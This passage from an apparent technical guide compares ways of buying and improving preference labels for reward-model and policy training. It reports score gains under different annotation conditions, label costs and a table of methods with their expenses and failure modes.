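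How people checked the labels also mattered. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each resulting set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
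| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain may be noise, since the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test. The 3.2-point gain is less likely to be. Even if raw labels really add 0.4 points, and the gain grows in proportion to the number of labels, the full protocol would be worth up to eight times the price per label. Filtering by AI judges alone added only 0.1 points. Showing the judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added another 0.9, so a team can also use its expensive labels to improve filtering. All these scores measure reward models, so the gains for a policy could be smaller.

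A team can also get more from each label by buying labels during training. In *D2PO* (2024), people or models label some of the current policy's responses, and a second model trained on those labels judges many more. On a simple word-collecting task, this method needed 100 labels to match the result of training on 300 labels alone. Methods that used only preferences collected in advance did much worse, even with far more data. In one experiment, 500 labels from GPT-4 cost $60, or $0.12 each. That is about 12 times the 2026 price of 32 votes from an open model.

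Active selection stretches a labelling budget too, although Melikidze and colleagues had to generate 30 responses per prompt to make it work.

### Comparing the methods

The methods in this table can work together. A team might sample first, revise the failures and send the remaining prompts to a writer.

| Method | Main expense | Efficient when | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | Generating and checking responses | The policy sometimes succeeds and checks are cheap | Hard prompts use up the budget, and a large N favours responses that the reward model overrates |
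| Follow-up prompting | Extra generations per attempt | Success rises by more than the cost per attempt | Revisions keep the draft's faults or spoil good drafts |
| Human editing | Skilled reading and correction | The best attempt is nearly right | Editors cut text or ignore the main fault |
| Human writing | Expert wages | The policy almost never succeeds, or people must check every attempt | The policy learns the writer's habits along with the content |
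| Stronger model | Access fees or computing | It can answer prompts that the policy can't, and its licence allows training | The policy picks up its length and style |
| Pairs from a larger and a smaller model | Generating two responses | The larger model is about as good as the policy | Model size is a poor guide when both responses are wrong |
| Active selection | Many candidates per label | One label costs much more than one response | The candidates are too similar |
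| AI labels | Computing | Prompts are ordinary and the judge's biases are known | The same bias affects many labels |
| Carefully checked human labels | Annotators' time and tools | Wrong labels are holding back the reward model | The budget covers too few prompts |
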